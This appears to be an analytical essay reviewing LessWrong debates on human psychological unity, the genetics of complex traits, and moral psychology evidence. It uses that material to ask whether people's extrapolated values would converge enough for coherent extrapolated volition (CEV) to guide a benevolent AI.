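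Salamon was probably right about the genetics, but mattnewport was right that the result is a very different animal. A wolf and a collie have much the same drives, but only the collie can be trusted with sheep. If human drives vary in strength in the same way, Yudkowsky's argument could be correct and still be a poor guide to how alike people are in practice.

### Objections to the six-gene calculation

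Other commenters attacked the argument itself. Yudkowsky's one-in-a-million figure for six interdependent genes assumes that people inherit the genes independently. One of Sotala's readers pointed out that genes close together on a chromosome tend to pass to children as a block. If six genes never separated, they would behave like one gene, and anyone who had one of them would have the whole trait. Selection can also favour rearrangements that bring interdependent genes closer together.

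*A Supergene Determines Highly Divergent Male Reproductive Morphs in the Ruff* (Küpper et al., 2016) describes a wading bird with three kinds of male, which differ in size, plumage and mating behaviour. These differences come from an inverted stretch of chromosome containing more than a hundred genes. The inversion keeps those genes from mixing with the ordinary version. Yudkowsky's statement that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal" in sexual species is therefore too strong. But the ruff's inversion is millions of years old, and geneticists have found nothing comparable behind the differences between human minds.

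A reader called Fly objected that people don't choose mates at random from the whole species. Fly imagined a million people in bands of 30. By chance, three of the six genes become common in one band and the other three in another, and then the two bands meet and have children. Suppose each band has only its own three genes, one copy of each gene is enough, and the bands merge in equal numbers. After a generation or two of random mating, a person has each gene with probability 3/4. Someone with one of the genes has the other five with probability (3/4)⁵, or about 24 percent, compared with one in 100,000 in Yudkowsky's version. If the complete trait gives 10 percent more surviving children, the average benefit to each gene is about 2.4 percent, which is easily enough for selection to act on.

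Fly's scenario needs a lucky meeting, and marriage with outsiders would keep diluting the combination. If it works, it shows how a complex trait could get started while its genes are rare in the species as a whole, but not that the trait would stay rare. Fly expected the genes to keep spreading until most people had them, so Yudkowsky's conclusion would still hold in the end.

The same is true of an objection from Tim Tyler, who comments as timtyler. Tyler argued that gene B can spread when only 20 percent of the population has gene A, which it depends on, provided that B does no harm in people without A. If B gives a 5 percent advantage alongside A, its average advantage across the population is 1 percent, slightly more than the median that Akbari and colleagues measured for recent human selection. B can still spread if it harms the other 80 percent of people, as long as the harm is less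 than a quarter of the benefit.

Tyler is right about two genes, but a new gene's advantage shrinks quickly as the number of genes it depends on grows. A sixth gene that needed five others, each at 20 percent, would get only 0.03 percent of its full advantage. As B becomes common, A also becomes more useful and spreads. Some other force would have to hold A at 20 percent to keep the population permanently divided.

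Frequency-dependent selection could be that force. It favours a type when it is rare and penalises it when it is common, so no type takes over. In a standard model, animals compete for a prize worth 2 units, and a fighter beaten by another fighter loses 10 units to injury. Fighters do well among peaceful animals but badly among other fighters, and the two types do equally well when 20 percent of the animals are fighters. Razib Khan, who writes about genetics, suggested to Yudkowsky that selection of this kind might act on human personality types, with many uncommon types persisting at low frequencies.

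Tyler gave blood types and sickle-cell anaemia as examples of lasting variation. Another reader answered that these involve single genes and so belong to the simple variation that Yudkowsky already accepted. That answers Tyler's examples, but it doesn't rule out lasting variation between complex designs. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, a genetic switch between two complex designs, and thought only sex could keep such a switch in two states, but frequency-dependent selection could also do this.

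Even then, everyone might carry the genes for both designs, just as men carry genes for building a uterus. The unity would be in the genome, and adult minds could still be quite different. The model also doesn't require different types of people, because the same balance exists if everybody fights 20 percent of the time. A switch doesn't have to be genetic either. Tyler noted that one genome can produce different bodies in different environments, as with jockeys and sumo wrestlers. Evolutionary psychologists often explain differences between people this way. Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind* describes their view as one common nature responding to different local circumstances.

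### Sotala on cultures and individuals

Tyler also thought it trivially true that people don't all share the same machinery, because machinery breaks. Sotala agreed and said psychological unity was probably true to some degree between cultures, but "far less so on the level of individuals". His extreme example was people who have lost half their brain and still seem to have normal intelligence.

The post is about differences between populations, whereas the comment suggests that populations are fairly alike and that the big differences are between individuals. The two views are compatible, but only the post's claim depends on the book's evidence about regional selection.

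Sotala developed the point in *Problems in evolutionary psychology*, posted on 13 August 2010 and aimed mainly at amateurs who invent evolutionary explanations. He wrote that lists of human universals describe cultures rather than individuals. Every known tribe has people who read facial expressions, love their children and enjoy stories, but some individuals do none of these things. Selection for sexual desire must have been about as strong as selection gets, yet some people have no interest in sex.

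When a reader objected that such variation doesn't rule out evolved universals, Sotala said he had not meant that it did. He wanted to warn against assuming too much about particular people, and he thought the point might be out of place in that post. But he also wrote that nobody should appeal to evolutionary psychology to show that a behaviour is universal today, because it can "at most weakly suggest such things". This objection applies to Yudkowsky's genetic argument as much as to Cochran and Harpending's.

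### Comparing minds directly

One of Sotala's readers asked why anyone would use shaky speculation about genes to find out whether minds differ when researchers could compare the minds themselves. The objection seems right. Genes might help explain a difference or show how hard it would be to change, but they are an indirect way to find out whether it exists.

Twin studies are the largest body of direct evidence. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are probably part of the reason. For example, if identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.35, doubling the gap gives a heritability of 50 percent, meaning that genetic differences account for half of the variation in that population. *Meta-Analysis of the Heritability of Human Traits Based on Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined results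 on 17,804 traits, many of them psychological, from more than 14 million twin pairs, and found an average heritability of 49 percent. The method can overstate the role of genes if identical twins also have more similar environments, but the error would have to be very large for the true figure to be near zero.

High heritability may be compatible with psychological unity, as Harpending's reasoning in the Q&A suggests. He argued that intelligence "must be simple in some way since it is so heritable", whereas the ability to learn a language in childhood hardly varies and so is probably complex. A trait that everyone has in the same form has no genetic variation to measure. The twin results fit this account, since 69 percent of the traits matched a model in which genetic effects simply add up. People seem to differ mostly in many small settings rather than in whole designs. The figures also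 concern differences within populations, so they support Sotala's comment about individuals but neither strengthen nor weaken the book's claim about populations.

Some differences are more than a matter of degree. Khan mentioned that perhaps 2 percent of people are face-blind, and that many had gone unnoticed because they work around the problem and don't talk about it. Similarly, some people have never been able to picture things in their minds, a condition that Zeman, Dewar and Della Sala (2015) named aphantasia in *Lives without Imagery*. Dance, Ipser and Simner (2022), in *The Prevalence of Aphantasia*, estimated that about 4 percent of people have faint imagery or none, and that fewer than 1 percent have none.

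These are self-reports, and people might just describe the same experience differently. But *The Pupillary Light Response as a Physiological Index of Aphantasia* (Kay, Keogh and colleagues, 2022) reports a physical difference. Most people's pupils shrink slightly when they imagine something bright, and the researchers found no sign of this in people with aphantasia.

Yudkowsky could say that aphantasia is a broken adaptation, which his account allows, but many people with aphantasia live ordinary lives and reach adulthood without realising that others literally see pictures. If every missing capacity counts as a breakage, no individual can be evidence against universality. Brigandt (2025), in *Human Cognitive Diversity*, asks how such diversity fits with the idea of a single human nature, and connects the question to neurodiversity and disability. Aphantasia also shows a weakness in Donald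 Brown's list of universals, which Yudkowsky relied on, because anthropologists record what people do, and two people can do the same things while having quite different experiences.

Yudkowsky's best direct evidence for unity was facial expressions, but that evidence is now disputed. In the classic study, *Constants across Cultures in the Face and Emotion* (1971), Ekman and Friesen told short stories to the Fore, an isolated people in New Guinea, and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs. They mostly picked the expected one, though they had trouble telling fear from surprise. Critics object that a short list of options steers people towards the expected answer. In *Perceptions of Emotion from Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (2014), Gendron and colleagues let Himba villagers in Namibia sort photographs freely, and their groupings did not match the six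 standard emotions. In *The Fear Gasping Face as a Threat Display in a Melanesian Society* (2016), Crivelli and colleagues found that Trobriand Islanders tended to see anger and threat in the face that Westerners read as fear.

Newer evidence also supports Yudkowsky. *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (Cowen et al., 2021) used machine learning to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in the same kinds of situation everywhere, and about 70 percent of the pattern was common to all 12 regions compared. People who post videos online have seen a lot of each other's faces, so the study can't show whether isolated groups would follow the same pattern. Together, the studies suggest that people share much of how they express emotion but learn some of it locally. That is less uniform than Yudkowsky claimed in 2008, but it doesn't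 support Cochran and Harpending either, because nothing in these studies indicates that the differences are genetic.

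## Whether different minds would still agree after reflection

Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* argues only that minds differ. His readers brought up coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in the comments. Roko pointed out there that people on LessWrong had been using psychological unity both to explain why humans find it so hard to imagine a non-human mind and to argue that few moral disagreements would survive extrapolation.

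Roko accepted the explanation, agreeing that even a well-travelled person has met nobody different enough to prepare them for an AI that cares only about paperclips. But he thought that Joshua Greene and Jonathan Haidt, who both study moral psychology, had refuted the claim about disagreement, because morality is "universal in form but local in content". On this view, everyone has the same moral machinery but it doesn't produce the same values in everyone, so the argument doesn't need Cochran and Harpending's claims about genetics.

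### A shared moral sense with local content

The argument appears in Greene's doctoral dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth About Morality* (2002), and relies heavily on Haidt's work. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt proposed that people usually reach moral judgements by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In one of his stories, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately say it was wrong, give reasons that the story rules out, and still stand by their judgement.

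If that is typical, correcting people's facts may not change their values much. But a LessWrong reader compared the story to one about siblings who play Russian roulette and survive, whom most people would still condemn for taking the risk. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many people don't believe the assurance that no harm was done, so their judgement may depend on facts.

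To explain where moral intuitions come from, Greene follows Haidt in comparing morality to language. Children can learn any language, but adults have trouble telling apart speech sounds they never heard when young. In the same way, each culture develops some of the moral intuitions that children are ready to have and lets others fade. Western children often start worrying about "cooties", an imaginary contamination, at about seven or eight, and later lose interest. In Orissa, in eastern India, children grow up with strict rules about who may enter a temple or a kitchen, and menstruating mothers warn their children not to touch them. These children come to feel that pollution is real.

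Greene also describes a study of Japanese children whose fathers had temporary jobs in America. Children who spent a few years there between the ages of nine and fifteen tended to pick up American ways of dealing with friends, while those who had been there only when younger showed no lasting effect. Those who arrived after fifteen often knew the American rules very well but felt awkward following them.

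All this evidence is about the values people have now, but extrapolation is supposed to do more than give people more information. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky imagines that Bob no longer accepts his Christian upbringing as a valid influence, but that it still distorts how he weighs the arguments about abortion. Extrapolation would remove this distortion because Bob disowns it. But if a Brahmin has thought about her upbringing and is glad of it, extrapolation would leave its influence in place.

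CEV is also based on what people would want if they had "grown up farther together". If children absorb much of their morality from the people around them, a shared upbringing should give them more of the same values, so Greene and Haidt's argument supports convergence under this condition. But the outcome depends on which surroundings people share. The Japanese children moved towards American norms because they were in America, and American children in Japan might well have moved towards Japanese ones.

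*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a later LessWrong post, makes a similar point about a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief. Under other circumstances he might have become a vegetarian mathematician, and according to the post, neither set of values is what he "really" wants. A commenter replied that CEV is based on what the improved self thinks the present self should want, not on what the improved self wants for itself. Similarly, you can recommend a film you don't want to see again. The correction is fair, but the hunter could have many improved selves, and they might give him different advice.

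Greene is more hopeful about reflection than Roko's use of him suggests. In Edge's *A New Science of Morality, Part 2*, he compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode, which is slow but can handle new problems. In *Part 1*, Haidt compares morality to taste. Everyone has the same few kinds of taste receptor, but cuisines still differ, and a chemistry lesson won't make anyone enjoy a dish they hate. Roko was right that shared machinery doesn't guarantee shared values, but "refuted" is too strong, because neither Greene nor Haidt had tested what people would value after the kind of reflection CEV describes.

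### The step that genetics does not supply

Nobody in the thread set out the whole objection from diverse minds to the failure of CEV. It needs something like these steps:

1. People's minds differ, partly for genetic reasons.
2. Some of the differences affect what people value, and not only how well they pursue it.
3. These differences in values would remain if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.
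4. People's extrapolated volitions would therefore diverge.
5. They would diverge on most important questions, leaving few wishes that many people strongly share and few strongly oppose.
6. CEV acts only on wishes of that kind, so it would have little to act on.

Twin studies support the first step well for individuals, and the second somewhat. Sotala's evidence about populations is weaker. None of this evidence supports the third step. Heritability describes the causes of variation in the environments where researchers measured it, and nobody has lived in an environment like the one CEV imagines. Even a complete list of the alleles that affect the mind wouldn't show which of their effects people would want to keep. The fifth step needs evidence too, because people could disagree about a lot and still agree on enough for an AI to act on.

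PhilGoetz went straight from the first step to CEV, writing that Yudkowsky's proposals assume enough psychological unity for one AI to optimise human experience according to one value system. Carl Shulman, another reader, replied, "For idealized human preference," meaning that people's actual values can differ as long as their idealised ones agree. PhilGoetz didn't see how this helped, since even talking about idealised human preference, he answered, assumes either psychological unity or moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks.

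CEV's procedure assumes neither, because it allows for finding no agreement. PhilGoetz has a much better case against expecting it to find much agreement. He names the two obvious reasons why people would end up with the same values.

Yudkowsky can't easily choose moral realism. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), he argues that "right" refers to a fixed question embodied in us, much as a calculator is built to work out what 2 + 3 is, not what it will display. The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments where each person's question comes from, and said that philosophers would usually call this view anti-realism. If each person's question is in their own head, different people may be asking different questions. Yudkowsky then needs the questions to be similar, which is a form of psychological unity.

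Even if moral realism is true, human values might not converge. Richard Chappell, who thinks morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents, told Yudkowsky that some humans are "irrevocably unreasonable", meaning that no argument would persuade them. CEV extrapolates the values of actual people, so it could miss the moral facts even if there are some.

### Gay sex and religious condemnation

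The thread's most useful example began with a reader called Jack, who thought the trolley problem was a fairly harmless source of disagreement. He worried more that some people have desires central to their happiness that others find repugnant. Another reader, Mass_Driver, took gay sex and Christian fundamentalism as the obvious case and argued that the dispute was really about facts. Mass_Driver suggested that a fundamentalist who imagined a world where Jesus was only a charismatic preacher would say gay sex was fine there. Mass_Driver also suggested that a gay atheist would call gay sex a sin if he imagined a world where the New Testament was the word of a God whose opinions determined what was right.

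If so, knowledge would end the dispute. Jack doubted that scripture was the real motive, because people who have never read the Bible feel the same revulsion, and feel it towards many other sexual practices. He suspected that Haidt's idea of moral purity explained the revulsion better. The Bible would then mostly be a justification, and someone who lost their faith might still feel the disgust. Mass_Driver said he was convinced for now.

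Haidt had some evidence for this. When he and Matthew Hersh interviewed liberal and conservative students, the students' emotional reactions predicted their moral judgements better than their beliefs about harm did. Haidt reports that the two groups differed most over homosexuality and much less over consensual incest. The liberals had stopped condemning homosexuality but still moralised about some other sexual behaviour.

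Jack himself thought that a tolerant upbringing and admirable television characters could weaken or even eliminate this kind of disgust. Gallup's polls suggest that something did weaken it. The share of Americans who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022, before slipping to 64 percent in 2023. Genes can't have changed that quickly. But the polls don't show whether people changed their views by reflecting or absorbed new ones from those around them, as Greene and Haidt's theory would predict.

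What people think of their own disgust matters for CEV. Someone who is ashamed of it is like Yudkowsky's Fred, whose hatred of Steve doesn't count because Fred himself rejects it as a reason to kill. Someone who regards disgust as moral perception might keep it however much they learned, and the disagreement over gay sex would then survive. Even so, gay people and many others would strongly oppose a wish to forbid gay sex, so the AI should not enforce the ban.

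### Autism and consequentialism

Roko's own example of a mental difference that affects values was Asperger's syndrome, which clinicians now diagnose as autism. He claimed that people who have it are more drawn to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best expected results. Yudkowsky expected values to converge because minds are alike. Roko found this ironic, since he thought the movement to build a benevolent superintelligence existed because it attracted an unusual kind of mind.

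His evidence was mostly the people he had met, along with a review reporting that people with Asperger's gave more weight to outcomes and less to intentions, for instance by judging accidental harm more harshly. That isn't quite consequentialism as Roko defined it, since someone who causes an accident may have chosen the action with the best expected results.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Selective Impairment of Cognitive Empathy for Moral Judgment in Adults with High Functioning Autism* (Gleichgerrcht et al., 2013) found that autistic adults were more willing than others to sacrifice one person to save several. *Divergent Roles of Autistic and Alexithymic Traits in Utilitarian Moral Judgments* (Patil et al., 2016) found no overall difference. People with stronger autistic traits tended to make fewer such choices, while people with more alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's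 own emotions that is common in autistic people, tended to make more, and the two tendencies roughly cancelled out. Roko's claim may hold for some autistic people, but not as a general rule.

Jack suggested that these people were attracted to consistent systems of any kind. He thought they would have worked on theology or natural law in the Middle Ages, and that some choose libertarian rights today. If Jack was right, making people more consistent needn't make them agree. Two people who hold the same conflicting intuitions can each become consistent by giving up a different one, which would reduce what Yudkowsky calls muddle without producing convergence.

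A reader called steven0461 offered a more optimistic explanation, that autistic people have a head start towards a conclusion that informed people eventually reach. Moral philosophers are about as informed as people get on this question, and they haven't reached it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 31 percent of responding philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32 percent towards duty-based ethics and 37 percent towards virtue ethics. Brian Leiter's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010), a talk for the National Humanities Center, draws on Nietzsche to argue from the disagreement among philosophers, who have debated the foundations of morality for more than two thousand years without settling them. This is evidence against easy convergence, though philosophers are still far from CEV's idealised people, who could live for a million years and inspect their own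 motives.

It is also unclear which judgement to extrapolate. A reader, Vladimir_M, doubted that many people who would in theory push a fat man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley could bring themselves to cut his throat. Roko answered that a person can want to do something and be unable to. Vladimir_M replied that if you don't do something, and no outside force stopped you, you didn't want to do it. If that were true, CEV's reference to "the people we wished we were" would make little sense.

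SilasBarta answered by imagining a gunman who forces a smoker to stop smoking and a jogger to stop jogging. The smoker would eventually be grateful, but the jogger would stay resentful. That seems a sensible test of which wishes to keep, but it is harder to apply to the trolley problem, because someone who refuses to cut a throat might later either wish they had been braver or be thankful that they couldn't do it.

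### Moral judgement across countries and after discussion

The largest study of the trolley problem, *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants*, fits Roko's slogan well. Awad and colleagues (2020) surveyed volunteers online about three ways to save five people that would each kill one person. On average across countries, 81 percent approved of diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person. 72 percent approved when that track looped back to the five, so that the person's body was needed to stop the trolley. Only 51 percent approved of pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. The order was the same in every country, but the level of approval varied a lot. People were less willing to approve of a sacrifice in countries where it is hard to leave old friends and find new ones.

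So people everywhere seem to agree on which things are worse than others, but not on which are bad enough to forbid. Internet users who volunteer for moral puzzles aren't a fair sample of humanity. They also answered quickly, so the study measures their present judgements, not the ones they would reach after reflection.

A 2019 experiment provides some evidence about what happens when people learn more and talk to each other. James Fishkin and other researchers brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. The participants read balanced briefing papers, discussed policy in small moderated groups and questioned experts, while a control group only answered surveys. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) reports that Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply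 to enter legally fell from about 79 percent to 40 percent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from about 62 percent to 21 percent.

Those are big changes for one weekend, and they count against the idea that political disagreements come only from fixed differences between minds. But the questions were about policies, where facts about costs and effects matter a lot. Two people can stop supporting the same policy for different reasons, and a friendly group also pressures its members to compromise. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on disgust at homosexuality over the length of time CEV would involve.

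### What "coherent" promises

Yudkowsky's best defence, which he gave in a comment from August 2008, is that he never claimed that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome. He explained that "coherent" means the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of an extrapolated volition, not that the volition must be coherent. Where reflection could lead to several outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them. This applies even to one person, whose reflection might have more than one outcome.

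A small example shows how much this rule could leave for an AI to do. Suppose Ann and Ben care only about welfare and purity. Ann gives welfare a weight of 0.7 and purity 0.3, and Ben reverses the weights. One future scores 10 for welfare and 2 for purity, and another scores 4 and 9. Ann rates them 7.6 and 5.5, while Ben rates them 4.4 and 7.5, so they disagree about which is better, and more facts won't help if both already know the scores. But they both give a rating of 1 to a third future that scores 1 for welfare and 1 for purity, so an AI could block that future with their full agreement.

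Most plausible human differences are probably differences in how much people care about the same things. CEV might then do little more than prevent disasters. That would still be very valuable, but it is much less than many people hoped a benevolent superintelligence would do. Such limited agreement also isn't what Yudkowsky's metaethics needs if "right" is to mean roughly the same thing to everyone.

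In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, agreed that something like moral realism could be true if human values strongly converged under better information and more time to think. But he complained that nobody had really argued for strong convergence, and he didn't know why Yudkowsky found it plausible. Another reader pointed him to the essay on psychological unity, whose argument Sotala attacked. Others asked what would happen to psychopaths, or to ordinary people who value revenge. Muehlhauser's complaint seems right, because Yudkowsky gave reasons to hope for convergence but no argument that it would be strong.

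Stuart Armstrong suggested in *CEV: Coherence Versus Extrapolation* (2014) that extrapolation might even increase disagreement. He noted that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but their ideologies matter more when they vote, and more still if they run a whole society. A superintelligence would be deciding questions on that scale or larger. If Armstrong is right, the agreement we see in daily life is a poor guide to how much agreement CEV would find.

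Leibo, Vezhnevets, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) go further and question whether convergence should be the goal. In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt*, they reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They would treat lasting disagreement as normal and let different communities set different rules for AI. This approach doesn't depend on convergence, but somebody still has to decide what happens when the communities' rules conflict.

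Thomas Cederborg worries about the opposite failure, in which an AI finds too much to act on. In *A Problem Shared by Many Different Alignment Targets* (2025), he objects that proposals like CEV give individuals no special say in whether the AI acts on other people's wishes about them. If enough people still wanted to see heretics punished after reflection, a heretic's objection might count as only one among billions. Yudkowsky's requirement that a wish face no strong disagreement offers some protection, but how much depends on how the AI weighs a few people's intense opposition against a large majority.

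Not everyone has become more pessimistic. In April 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, published a post called *Vladimir Putin's CEV Is Probably Not That Bad*. Putin's CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is what he would want after reflection. The title's claim could be true even if Putin and his victims would want different futures, as long as other people could live with the one he would want.
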